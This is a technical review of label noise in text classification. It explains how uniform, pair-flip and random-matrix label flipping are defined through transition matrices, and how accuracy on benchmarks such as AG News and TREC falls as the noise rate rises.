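# Label noise in text classification: uniform and class-asymmetric flipping, and how accuracy falls as noise rises

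## How the effect of wrong labels on text classifiers is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort news stories by topic or questions by the kind of answer they call for. It learns from texts that a person or another program has already labelled with a class. Some of these labels are wrong. Researchers call such errors label noise, and the share of wrong labels in the training data is the noise rate, written ε. To study how label noise affects a classifier, researchers usually add errors to a clean dataset on purpose, either spreading them evenly over the other classes (uniform flipping) or directing them towards particular classes (class-asymmetric flipping).

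For each text the classifier outputs a probability for every class. Training changes the weights of the network, step by step, so as to lower the cross-entropy loss. For n examples with texts xᵢ and labels yᵢ this is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the labelled class. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the label is right. If a football report carries the label Business, a classifier that correctly puts nearly all its probability on Sports incurs a large loss, and the next update moves the weights towards the mistake.

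Wrong labels come from several sources. *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling* (Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe, 2021) notes that crowd workers on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk make errors because the right label is ambiguous, they work fast or they lack experience. Keyword rules are cheaper than human annotators but often less accurate. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) used news headlines in two African languages labelled by such rules, one of which identified the class "Africa" using a list of African countries and capitals. The rules mislabelled 33.28% of the Yorùbá training headlines and 50.37% of the Hausa ones. Large language models now label training data too, and *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cautions that injected noise is only a stand-in for their errors.

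### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets.

| Benchmark | What the classes are | Classes | Training texts | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | news topics | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 |
| TREC | question types | 6 | 5,452 | 500 |
| DBpedia | topics of encyclopedia entries | 14 | 504,000 | 70,000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | online discussion groups | 20 | about 11,300 | about 7,500 |

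AG News began as a collection of more than a million articles from over 2,000 sources, according to its Hugging Face dataset page, *ag_news*. The benchmark keeps only the four largest classes (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech), with 30,000 training texts in each, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue. One training text on Hugging Face, headlined "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black", is labelled Business. TREC consists of short factual questions that people labelled by hand. Its six classes are abbreviations, entities, descriptions, humans, locations and numbers. In Hugging Face's *TREC QC* listing, "What films featured the character Popeye Doyle?" is labelled as an entity question, and a question about how serfdom developed in Russia is labelled as a description question.

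The DBpedia figures come from *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (Jindal, Pressel and colleagues, 2019). Papers report slightly different training sizes for the same benchmark because they set aside different amounts for validation. For AG News, Garg and colleagues held out 8,000 texts and Zhu and colleagues held out 12,000. The difference in size between AG News and TREC matters more than these variations. TREC has about 900 training questions per class on average, and its classes are uneven in size, so a given noise rate leaves far fewer correct examples to learn from than in AG News.

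### The standard experiment

Nearly every study of injected noise follows the same routine.

1. Take a benchmark, treat its published labels as correct, and put the test texts aside.
2. Choose a noise rate and a rule for where the errors go. A table of probabilities, the transition matrix, expresses both.
3. Go through the training labels and replace each one at random according to that table.
4. Train a classifier on the result, with or without some method meant to limit the damage.
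5. Measure accuracy on the test texts, whose labels nobody has changed.

Jindal and colleagues injected errors into the training labels of AG News and TREC at noise rates from 0 to 70%, ran each setting five times, and averaged the results. The test labels have to stay clean because wrong ones would distort the measured accuracy. If 40% of them were wrong, even a perfect classifier would agree with only 60%. Because researchers inject the errors themselves, they know exactly which training labels are wrong and can track the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples separately.

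The network in step 4, the backbone, has changed over the years. Jindal and colleagues used a convolutional network (CNN), which passes filters over windows of a few words. Each word is represented by a vector of numbers learned beforehand from unlabelled text. Garg and colleagues added an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word and updates a running state. Zhu and colleagues used BERT, a network with 110 million weights that learns general patterns of language from large amounts of raw text before it sees any labels. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models of the same type. The most recent backbones are large language models. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) put a classification layer on Qwen3-1.7B and trained it on 50,000 AG News texts with human labels, 37.8% of them wrong. This model reached 69.9% accuracy, only slightly more than RoBERTa (68.1%)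 and DeBERTa (67.5%).

### Memorisation and when to stop training

The length of training affects the result as much as the choice of backbone. Networks can fit labels that have no connection with the data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced every label in an image dataset with a random one, and the usual training procedure still fitted all of them. But networks fit some labels sooner than others. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in two datasets and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on validation images (images kept out of training) peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and then fell.

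Thousands of correctly labelled sports reports have words and phrases in common, so one change to the weights lowers the loss on all of them. Random errors have no such common pattern, so the network has to fit them more or less one at a time. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) examined the wrongly labelled images separately and found that the network at first predicts the true class for many of them, and only later memorises the wrong label.

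Language models also learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels, with some differences. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on named-entity recognition, which means picking out names of people and places in text. Between the early learning and the memorisation, performance hardly changed for several epochs (passes through the training data). With 30% noise, performance on this plateau was only 0.9% lower than without noise. A network of the same design that started from random weights had no such plateau, so they attributed it to pre-training. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on sums, some with wrong answers. The models first learned to give the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, and only later memorised the wrong answers. This memorisation did not reduce their accuracy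 on new sums, though in text classification it usually does.

Accuracy on held-out data can peak during training and then fall. Early stopping remedies this by keeping the model from the peak. Many papers therefore report two accuracies on a clean test set, "best" for the early-stopped model and "last" for the model at the end of training. For an LSTM on TREC with 40% random noise, Garg and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 79.6% and a last accuracy of 54.8%. On AG News, at the same noise rate, the figures were 89.3% and 85.6%.

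That contrast can't be attributed to the texts alone, because Garg and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on TREC and 30 on AG News, and Arpit and colleagues found that larger datasets take longer to memorise. As a rough benchmark, *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives an accuracy near 1−ε for a network that fits all its noisy labels and makes the same errors in the same proportions on new data. That would be 60% here, a little above the TREC figure and far below the AG News figure. BERT also stays above this benchmark. With 40% uniform noise on AG News, Zhu and colleagues measured 92.4% with early stopping and 84.5% when they trained until the loss stopped falling.

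Garg and colleagues use "best" to mean the test accuracy of the model that did best on validation data. Many other studies use it to mean the highest test accuracy at any epoch, which can't be found without the test labels. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the two separately for this reason. Here, "best" always refers to the early-stopped model.

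### Clean or noisy validation labels

Early stopping needs validation data, whose labels may be clean or noisy. Someone with a noisy dataset generally has no clean validation set, so a study that uses one may make early stopping look better than it would be in practice. According to Zhu and colleagues, Tänzer and colleagues used clean validation labels for early stopping. Zhu, Jindal, Garg and their colleagues used noisy ones.

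Noisy validation labels can still identify the best classifier. Chen and colleagues proved that if the errors depend only on the true class, and the correct label is still the most frequent one within every class, then the classifier with the highest accuracy on the noisy distribution is also the best on the clean one. But noise shrinks the measured differences between classifiers. With four classes and 40% uniform noise, a perfect classifier agrees with 60% of the noisy labels. Each wrong class receives 13.3% of the labels, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time agrees with 0.9 × 60% plus 0.1 × 13.3%, or 55.3%. The gap between the two has shrunk from ten points to 4.7. At 70% noise they score 30.0% and 29.3%, and it takes a very large validation set to tell them apart. With 1,000 noisy validation examples, Chen and colleagues can only guarantee (with 99% probability) that the measured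 accuracy overstates the true noisy accuracy by no more than 4.8 points.

The measurements fit this arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained BERT models on AG News and compared stopping training based on clean validation labels with stopping based on noisy ones. The average difference in test accuracy was 0.10 points at 40% uniform noise, 0.56 at 60% and 1.96 at 70%. The choice of validation set therefore hardly matters at moderate rates of injected noise, but it does matter at the extreme rates where papers tend to report their largest gains.

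### Low loss as a sign of a correct label

If networks fit correct labels first, a low loss on an example partway through training suggests that its label is correct. Small-loss selection methods rely on this by training mainly on the low-loss examples or giving them more weight. Garg and colleagues plotted the losses for TREC with 40% noise. The losses were high for all examples at the start of training and low for all of them at the end, but at an early epoch they formed two clusters, one with mostly correct labels and the other with mostly wrong ones.

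According to *LiLAW* (2025), models should fit correct labels before wrong ones if, within each class, the true label is more common than any single wrong one. The noise rate can therefore exceed 50% if the errors are spread across several wrong labels. On AG News with 70% uniform noise, Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in over 90% of random pairs. The separation was much poorer for labels produced by keyword rules. In the *NoiseBench* (2024) experiments on named-entity recognition with real errors, models fitted the noisy labels from the first epochs, with no early clean phase. The evidence for small-loss selection is therefore strongest for noise that researchers inject themselves.

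### Errors in the "clean" benchmarks

The measurement starts by assuming that the published labels are correct. In *Noise Learning for Text Classification*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption and sorted the doubtful labels into three grades by how much annotators agreed with one another.

| Grade | Condition | TREC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | at least 90% of annotators agree on a different label | 1.94% | 0.00% |
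| Inexact | 60% to 90% agree on a different label | 2.58% | 0.12% |
| Ambiguous | fewer than 60% agree on any label | 3.16% | 0.49% |
| Total | | 7.68% | 0.61% |

Their examples include an AG News story about the discovery of water on Mars, which they relabelled from "World" to "Sci/Tech", and the TREC question "What is the best college in the country?", which they relabelled from "human" to "location". The second change is debatable, since TREC's "human" class also covers organisations.

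The totals are better read as a measure of doubt than as a count of mistakes. Liu and colleagues derived the 90% and 60% thresholds from ten hotel-management experts who judged Chinese hotel reviews as positive or negative. The derivation assumes that an expert who finds a review unclear is equally likely to pick either label. This two-label assumption does not apply to the six question types in TREC. Liu and colleagues also do not name the annotators for TREC and AG News.

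Even so, these figures are a reason to be wary of small differences between methods. If the 500 TREC test questions are typical of the whole dataset, about 38 of them have doubtful labels and about 10 have labels in the fatal grade. A lead of one percentage point is a net difference of five questions. On a test set of that size, a measured accuracy of around 90% also has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way from chance alone. Doubtful labels are much less of a problem in AG News, where they affect about 46 of 7,600 texts, but a lead of half a point is still smaller than that share.

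Wrong test labels can also change which method ranks first. Random errors lower all methods' scores by about the same amount, but if the errors follow a pattern, a model that has learned the pattern scores higher by reproducing them. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an average of 3.4% wrong labels in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks, and correcting them changed the rankings of models. In work with image classifiers, *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) found that the ranking on noisy evaluation labels depended strongly on how the errors arose.

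The training labels also contain errors, so the actual noise rate is higher than the nominal one. If 1.94% of TREC's training labels are clearly wrong before any noise is injected, the "0%" condition has about 2% noise, and a nominal 10% is closer to 12%. At a nominal 50%, the difference is only about one percentage point.

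## How uniform and class-asymmetric flipping are defined

The transition matrix T sets both the noise rate and where the errors go. Its entry T(i,j) is the probability that a text of true class i carries the label j. Each row belongs to one true class and adds up to 1, and the diagonal entry T(i,i) is the share of that class with correct labels. If class i makes up a share πᵢ of the data, the noise rate is

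ε = Σ πᵢ (1 − T(i,i)).

Using the matrix means assuming that label errors depend only on the true class, not on the text itself. Under this assumption, a Sports report on a cup final is as likely to be mislabelled Business as a Sports story about who paid for the stadium. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this an approximation of real errors. They think it can be useful where classes are so alike that a non-expert can't tell them apart whatever the example, as with dog breeds.

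Some papers transpose the matrix. Jindal and colleagues, for example, give each true class a column instead of a row. The orientation makes no difference for uniform flipping, but a reader who mistakes rows for columns in a matrix of asymmetric noise will get the direction of the errors backwards.

### Three ways to flip labels

In uniform flipping, each of the K − 1 wrong classes receives the same share of the errors:

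T(i,i) = 1 − ε, and T(i,j) = ε/(K − 1) for every other class j.

At 40% noise on AG News, the matrix is:

| True class | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Sports | 13.3% | 60% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Business | 13.3% | 13.3% | 60% | 13.3% |
| Sci/Tech | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 60% |

Of the 30,000 sports stories, about 18,000 keep their label and about 4,000 go to each of the other three classes.

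In a pair flip, all the errors of a class go to one other class:

T(i,i) = 1 − ε, T(i,j) = ε for one wrong class j, and 0 for the rest.

Usually j is simply the next class in the dataset's numbering, and the last class goes to the first:

| True class | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Sports | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Business | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
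| Sci/Tech | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Now about 12,000 sports stories carry the label Business. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) presents pair flipping as a simulation of labellers who confuse only very similar classes, but the numbering rule does not guarantee that the paired classes are similar. Business and Sci/Tech overlap, but few people would label a world news story Sports.

Random-matrix flipping lies between these two. Jindal and colleagues define it as

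T = (1 − ε)I + εΔ,

where I is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere) and Δ has zeros on the diagonal. For each true class, the other entries of Δ are random shares that add up to 1, with every possible split equally likely. One possible draw at 40% noise is:

| True class | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 60% | 22% | 6% | 12% |
| Sports | 5% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
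| Business | 8% | 3% | 60% | 29% |
| Sci/Tech | 14% | 9% | 17% | 60% |

With three wrong classes, the one that receives the most errors gets 61% of them on average. At 40% noise, that is about 24% of the texts in a class, compared with 13.3% under uniform flipping and 40% under a pair flip. Individual draws vary a lot, so two studies with "40% random noise" may have used quite different matrices.

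### Two classes

With two classes there is only one wrong label to give. The uniform formula puts ε/(2 − 1) = ε off the diagonal, which is exactly the pair flip:

| True class | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 − ε | ε |
| Negative | ε | 1 − ε |

Random-matrix flipping gives the same table. Zhu and colleagues were therefore also testing uniform noise when they tested "single-flip" noise on positive and negative film reviews.

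Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, report symmetric and asymmetric noise separately for SST-2, another set of film reviews with two classes. By their definitions, the two conditions are identical for this dataset. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights reached accuracies of 86.43% and 86.70% at 20% noise, and 64.62% and 65.88% at 40%. The gaps of 0.3 and 1.3 points can't be an effect of noise type, so they give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance, even when averaged over five runs.

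Noise in a two-class task can still be asymmetric if the classes have different error rates. Patrini and colleagues did this with film reviews, flipping 5% of the labels in one class and a larger share, N, in the other. If N is 40% and the classes are the same size, 22.5% of all labels are flipped.

### Diagonal dominance

Most methods for noisy labels need the correct label to remain the most frequent one within every true class. This condition is diagonal dominance:

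T(i,i) > T(i,j) for every class i and every wrong class j.

Under uniform flipping, the correct label remains more likely than any other label as long as the noise rate ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is 75% for the four classes of AG News and 83.3% for the six of TREC. Under a pair flip, this holds only below 50%, for any number of classes. The margin between the correct label and the most likely wrong one also shrinks faster under a pair flip. At 40% noise on AG News, the margin is 46.7 points for uniform flipping (60 minus 13.3) and 20 points for a pair flip (60 minus 40). This difference is the main reason asymmetric noise is harder at the same rate. Han and colleagues make this comparison with five classes, where 45% pair flipping leaves a margin of 10 points and 50% uniform flipping leaves 37.5.

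With random-matrix flipping, the correct label remains the most common one in every class at noise rates up to 50%. Above that, the outcome depends on the random draw of the matrix. On AG News, the correct label stays ahead in all four classes in only about 20% of draws at 60% noise, and in about one in 22,500 at 70%. TREC spreads the errors over more wrong classes, but the chance at 70% is still only about 1%. At 70% random-matrix noise, a wrong label is therefore almost certain to outnumber the correct one in at least one class, which does not happen with 70% uniform noise.

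Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, defend the assumption by arguing that a method that could learn the right classes from mostly wrong labels, without outside information, would have to prefer a less frequent label to the most frequent one. It would then fail on ordinary datasets, where the most frequent label is correct. They also cite noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets as evidence that correct labels usually dominate. This second argument is weaker, because an overall rate can hide a class in which most labels are wrong.

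Patrini and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after flipping 60% of the labels of five digits to a similar-looking digit (2 to 7, for example) and leaving the other five alone. Only about 30% of all the labels were wrong, but most images of the five affected digits had the wrong label. An ordinary network got 53.0% of the test digits right, roughly the result expected if it misread those five digits and read the others correctly. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they gave the training procedure the true transition matrix, but was only 64.9% with a matrix estimated from the noisy data. High accuracy is therefore possible even when the correct label is in the minority in some classes, but here it required the true matrix, which someone with a noisy dataset rarely has.

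### Nominal and real noise rates

The rate in a paper's table is not always the share of wrong labels. Jindal and colleagues define uniform noise as

T = (1 − p)I + p/K in every cell, including the diagonal.

In other words, with probability p they replace the label with one drawn from all K classes, and one time in K the draw returns the true class. They describe p as the overall probability of a label error, but under this formula the real rate is

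ε = p(K − 1)/K.

Under uniform flipping, a quarter of the AG News labels would still be right even at p = 100%. The random-matrix formula has zeros on the diagonal of Δ, so its nominal and real noise rates are equal.

| Nominal rate p | Uniform, AG News (K = 4) | Uniform, TREC (K = 6) | Uniform, DBpedia (K = 14) | Random-matrix, any dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 10% |
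| 20% | 15.0% | 16.7% | 18.6% | 20% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 27.9% | 30% |
| 40% | 30.0% | 33.3% | 37.1% | 40% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 41.7% | 46.4% | 50% |
| 60% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 55.7% | 60% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 70% |

The conversion assumes that their code followed the printed formula. If it did, comparing their uniform and random results at the same nominal rate makes random noise look worse than it is, because more of the labels are wrong under random noise. At a nominal 30% on AG News, their CNN without any noise handling reached 84.55% accuracy with uniform noise and 79.05% with random noise, a gap of 5.5 points. Their nominal 40% uniform condition would have a real rate of 30%, and there the CNN reached 79.96%, which is 0.91 points above the random-noise result.

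Under this formula, the correct label also remains the most common one at any p below 100%. On DBpedia, Jindal and colleagues went up to a nominal 90% noise, at which 16.4% of the labels in each class were still correct and each wrong class received only 6.4%.

Patrini and colleagues' rates need a different conversion because, in their asymmetric noise, N is the error rate of the affected classes only. In CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, they corrupted five of the ten classes (for example, they swapped some cat and dog labels and relabeled some trucks as automobiles). N = 20% therefore means that 10% of all labels are wrong, compared with 20% under symmetric noise. A standard network scored 85.0% with the asymmetric noise and 83.7% with the symmetric noise, but this is weak evidence about which kind is harder, since the asymmetric training set had half as many errors.

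### Names and formulas that clash

Definitions of "asymmetric" noise also vary. Patrini and colleagues use the term for any matrix in which the errors depend on the true class. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses it only for pair flips. Zhou and colleagues require some wrong class to be more likely than the others, but all classes to have the same error rate. Under their definition, the film-review noise with 5% errors in one class and 40% in the other would not count as asymmetric.

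| Paper | Its term | What the noise is |
|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | uniform | uniform flipping, with a real rate below the nominal one |
| Jindal and colleagues | random | random-matrix flipping |
| Jindal and colleagues | instance-dependent | asymmetric flipping with a different error rate for each class |
| Garg and colleagues | random | a fixed share of labels changed at random |
| Liu and colleagues | symmetric | uniform flipping |
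| Liu and colleagues | uniform; random | random-matrix flipping, with two ways of drawing the shares |
| Zhu and colleagues | single-flip | pair flip |
| Yuan and colleagues | asymmetric | pair flip |

Garg and colleagues describe their "random" noise only as randomly changing the labels of a given percentage of the texts. This most naturally means uniform flipping at the stated rate, not random-matrix flipping.

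Liu and colleagues define "uniform" noise by drawing the off-diagonal entries from a uniform distribution, so the entries are unequal. In their example with four classes and 20% noise, they range from 0.5% to 16.9%. Their "random" example is similar, with entries from 0.1% to 13.8%. They use "symmetric" for what others call uniform flipping, but their printed formula for it is wrong. It divides the errors by K instead of K − 1, so with four classes and 20% noise, each wrong class gets 5% and the row adds up to only 95%. Their figure shows the correct value, 6.7%.

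Yuan and colleagues' appendix has a more confusing error. It puts ε on the diagonal of the transition matrix and 1 − ε off it, for both pair flips and symmetric noise. Under that formula, their "20%" condition would have 80% wrong labels. Their results rule this out. On TREC, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.2% at 20% asymmetric noise to 87.4% at 40%, whereas the printed formula would make the 20% condition the noisier of the two. Among the examples that small-loss selection kept, 81.5% of labels were correct at 20% noise and 59.4% at 40%, close to the 80% and 60% that random selection would give under the usual definition. The appendix evidently swaps the two terms, so the noise rates stated for the experiments can be read in the usual sense.

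### Where the noise models came from

Angluin and Laird introduced the oldest of these models, random classification noise, in 1988 for two-class tasks. In this model, every label flips with the same probability, which is below one half. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) studied class-conditional noise, in which the two classes may have different flip rates. The transition matrix extends this idea to any number of classes.

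Pair flips entered deep learning through image experiments. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) applied one fixed random permutation of the ten digits to each MNIST training label with a set probability. Patrini and colleagues instead chose pairs that look alike, to mimic real mistakes. Later text experiments mostly went back to an arbitrary rule, flipping labels to the next class in the numbering. If every class flips this way and the last flips to the first, a balanced dataset stays balanced because each class gains as many labels as it loses. Patrini and colleagues' one-way flips make CIFAR-10 unbalanced, for example by relabeling some trucks as automobiles.

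### Errors that depend on the text

In instance-dependent noise, also called feature-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the text as well as on its true class. A transition matrix cannot fully describe this noise, because it records only average error rates for each class. Suppose 40% of business stories are mislabeled Sci/Tech. The matrix is the same whether these errors are scattered at random or fall on nearly every story about a technology company, but in the second case a classifier can learn to associate words in those stories with the wrong label. According to *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), human errors correlate with the text in this way. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) adds that labels from automatic rules are prone to the same problem.

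Researchers can inject such noise too, but they have to decide which texts get wrong labels. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) lists several options from work on images, such as making errors more likely near the boundary between two classes or giving subgroups different error rates. For text, Garg and colleagues made errors depend on the words "How" and "What" or on question length in TREC, and on the news agencies AP and Reuters in AG News. Yuan and colleagues trained an LSTM, picked texts that it misclassified, and used its wrong predictions as the new labels. To reach 40% noise without counting a text twice, the LSTM must misclassify at least 40% of the texts, so the errors may reflect a poor classifier's weaknesses more than a human annotator's.

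## Why class-asymmetric flipping is harder in theory

One way to compare the two kinds of noise is to ask what an ideal learner would predict, with unlimited training texts and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern in them. Let p(i) be the probability that a text belongs to class i, and q(j) the probability that it carries the label j. If errors depend only on the true class,

q(j) = Σᵢ p(i) T(i,j).

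The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network outputs these noisy probabilities q. The ideal learner then predicts the class with the largest q, which is correct if that class also has the largest p. Noise that shrinks the gaps between classes therefore does not reduce the ideal learner's accuracy unless it also changes which class is most probable.

### Uniform flipping keeps the classes in order

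Under uniform flipping, class j keeps a share 1 − ε of its own probability and receives ε/(K − 1) of everything else, so

q(j) = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) p(j).

This is a straight line, the same for every class. Its slope is positive while ε is below 1 − 1/K, the same limit as for diagonal dominance (75% for AG News). Below that limit, a class with a higher true probability also has a higher noisy probability, however ambiguous the text is. At 40% noise on AG News the slope is 0.467, so true probabilities of 90% and 10% become 55.3% and 18.0%. The learner is less confident but predicts the same class. At 75% the line is flat and the labels carry no information, and above 75% the order reverses.

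In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) draw all possible probabilities for three classes as a triangle, divided into regions by which class is most probable. Uniform noise leaves the boundaries between regions in place, while pair flips and other transition matrices move them.

### Pair flips move the boundary between classes

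Under a pair flip, each class receives probability only from the class before it:

q(j) = (1 − ε) p(j) + ε p(j − 1).

Under class-asymmetric flipping with noise rate ε, a text that unambiguously belongs to class i has the label i with probability 1 − ε and the next class's label with probability ε. An ideal learner therefore classifies it correctly as long as ε is below 50%.

It loses ambiguous texts sooner. Suppose a text belongs to class i with probability a and to the next class with probability 1 − a. With three or more classes, the noisy probabilities of the two labels are (1 − ε)a and (1 − ε)(1 − a) + εa. The next class overtakes the true favourite when

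a < (1 − ε)/(2 − 3ε).

| Noise rate | How probable class i must be, uniform flipping | How probable class i must be, pair flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 53% |
| 20% | 50% | 57% |
| 30% | 50% | 64% |
| 40% | 50% | 75% |
| 45% | 50% | 85% |

Take a story about a phone maker's profits that has a 65% chance of being a Business story and a 35% chance of being Sci/Tech. In AG News, Sci/Tech follows Business in the numbering, and World follows Sci/Tech. At 40% noise the label probabilities are:

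| Label | No noise | Uniform flipping | Pair flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| Sports | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Business | 65% | 43.7% | 39.0% |
| Sci/Tech | 35% | 29.7% | 47.0% |

Under the pair flip, Sci/Tech keeps 60% of its own 35% and gains 40% of the 65% that belonged to Business, which is enough to make it the most likely label. This error occurs in only one direction, because if the story were 65% Sci/Tech and 35% Business, the flip would add to the correct class, and Sci/Tech would remain the most likely label with 53%.

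The same calculation works for any matrix. For a text that could belong to class i or class j, let mᵢ = T(i,i) − T(i,j) be the lead of the correct label among texts of class i, and mⱼ = T(j,j) − T(j,i) the lead among texts of class j. Label i beats label j when

a > mⱼ/(mᵢ + mⱼ).

The boundary stays at 50% if the two leads are equal, as they always are under uniform flipping. A pair flip makes them 1 − 2ε and 1 − ε. In the earlier random-matrix example with 40% noise, Business leads Sci/Tech by 31 points and Sci/Tech leads Business by 43, which moves the boundary to 58%. Unequal error rates also move the boundary when there are only two classes. When Patrini and colleagues flipped 5% of one class of film reviews and 40% of the other, the leads were 90 and 20 points. The ideal learner then classifies a review from the noisier class correctly only if that class is at least 82% likely.

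The effect of this shift depends on how many texts are ambiguous. Liu and colleagues' grading of AG News and TREC suggests that few are ambiguous to human readers. But a network that uses only some of the clues in a text will be unsure about many texts that a person finds obvious, and the relevant probability for that network is the probability of each class given the clues it uses. The shift should therefore hurt weak classifiers more than strong ones, and do the most harm when label errors go to a similar class.

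### With few texts, a wrong label can win by chance

Real datasets are finite, so a wrong label can outnumber the correct one among similar examples even when the correct label is more common on average. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) found in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* that an image network's output for a test image resembles the mix of labels among similar training images. They therefore modelled the network as a vote among those neighbours and derived the probability that the correct label wins.

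Their formula gives a large difference between the noise types for a text with 10 similar training texts, all of the same true class, at 40% noise and with four classes. Under a pair flip, the wrong class outnumbers the correct one if at most four of the ten labels are correct, which happens in about 17% of cases. Under uniform flipping, the errors are split among three wrong classes, and one of them outnumbers the correct class in only about 4% of cases. Ties occur in another 20% of cases under the pair flip and 5% under uniform flipping.

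More data helps in both cases, but overcoming a pair flip takes more of it. With 50 similar texts, the wrong class still wins about 6% of the time under a pair flip, compared with less than 0.01% under uniform flipping. This is one reason to expect a larger gap between the noise types on TREC than on the much larger AG News.

In experiments on images with early stopping, Drory and colleagues found that accuracy under pair flips held up until the noise rate neared 50%, after which the networks learned the wrong labels. Under uniform noise, accuracy fell noticeably only near a nominal rate of 90%, which with ten classes means that about 81% of labels are actually wrong.

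The earlier paper *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) showed that a network can learn the correct class even when the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues kept a fixed set of correctly labelled digits and added up to 100 randomly labelled copies of each. With 100 copies, the correct label made up 10.9% of the labels for a digit and each wrong one 9.9%, yet a convolutional network reached 91% accuracy. They then added 20 noisy labels per clean one and made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform result until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

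That agrees with the prediction for an ideal learner, but the conditions were favourable because the number of correct labels never fell. In the standard text experiment, each injected error replaces a correct label. More noise also meant that more clean data was needed. Reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Rolnick and colleagues found that errors directed at easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors directed at random ones, the opposite of what the boundary argument suggests. However, their experiment is a weak test of that argument because handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous.

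They suggest that random errors largely cancel out when training averages over a batch of examples, because the errors pull the weights in different directions while the correct labels pull in the same one. By the same reasoning, errors from a pair flip cancel less, because all the errors in a class pull towards the same wrong label.

### Why a pair flip above 50% cannot be undone from the data

At 60% pair flip on AG News, 40% of football reports are labeled Sports and 60% are labeled Business. The same labels would result if football reports truly belonged to Business and 40% of their labels were flipped to the previous class, Sports. If the other three classes shift in the same way, the two cases produce identical datasets, and no method can tell from the texts and labels alone which set of true classes produced them. Assuming the lower noise rate, which is the natural choice, gives the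 wrong class for every clear-cut text here.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, make the same point for two classes. Swapping the classes and replacing each error share with its complement leaves the observed labels unchanged. They rule this out by requiring the shares of wrong labels within the two observed classes to add up to less than 100%. Most of the labels in one class can therefore be wrong if the other class has few enough errors. The limit for a pair flip is 50% because it corrupts every class at the same rate.

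A few clean labels, or knowledge of what the labels mean, would show how the labels had been flipped. A person reading the data would notice that the "Business" stories were about football. A network trained from random weights receives only class numbers, so it can't make that check.

Below 50% noise, the most frequent label is still a good guide for clear-cut texts, but the noise rate remains uncertain. If 60% of a group of similar texts carry the label Sports and 40% carry Business, they could be sports stories with 40% noise, or stories that fall between the two classes with no noise. Zhang and colleagues show that different pairs of matrices and true class probabilities can produce the same noisy probabilities. *Dual T* (2020) likewise describes the matrix as unidentifiable without some knowledge of the clean labels. The usual extra assumption is that every class has some texts that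 certainly belong to it, so all the disagreement among their labels must be noise.

### Losses that tolerate noise

Another approach is to change the loss function so that the same classifier minimises it with and without noise. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this works if the loss, summed over all K possible labels, is the same constant C for every prediction:

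Σᵢ L(f(x), i) = C.

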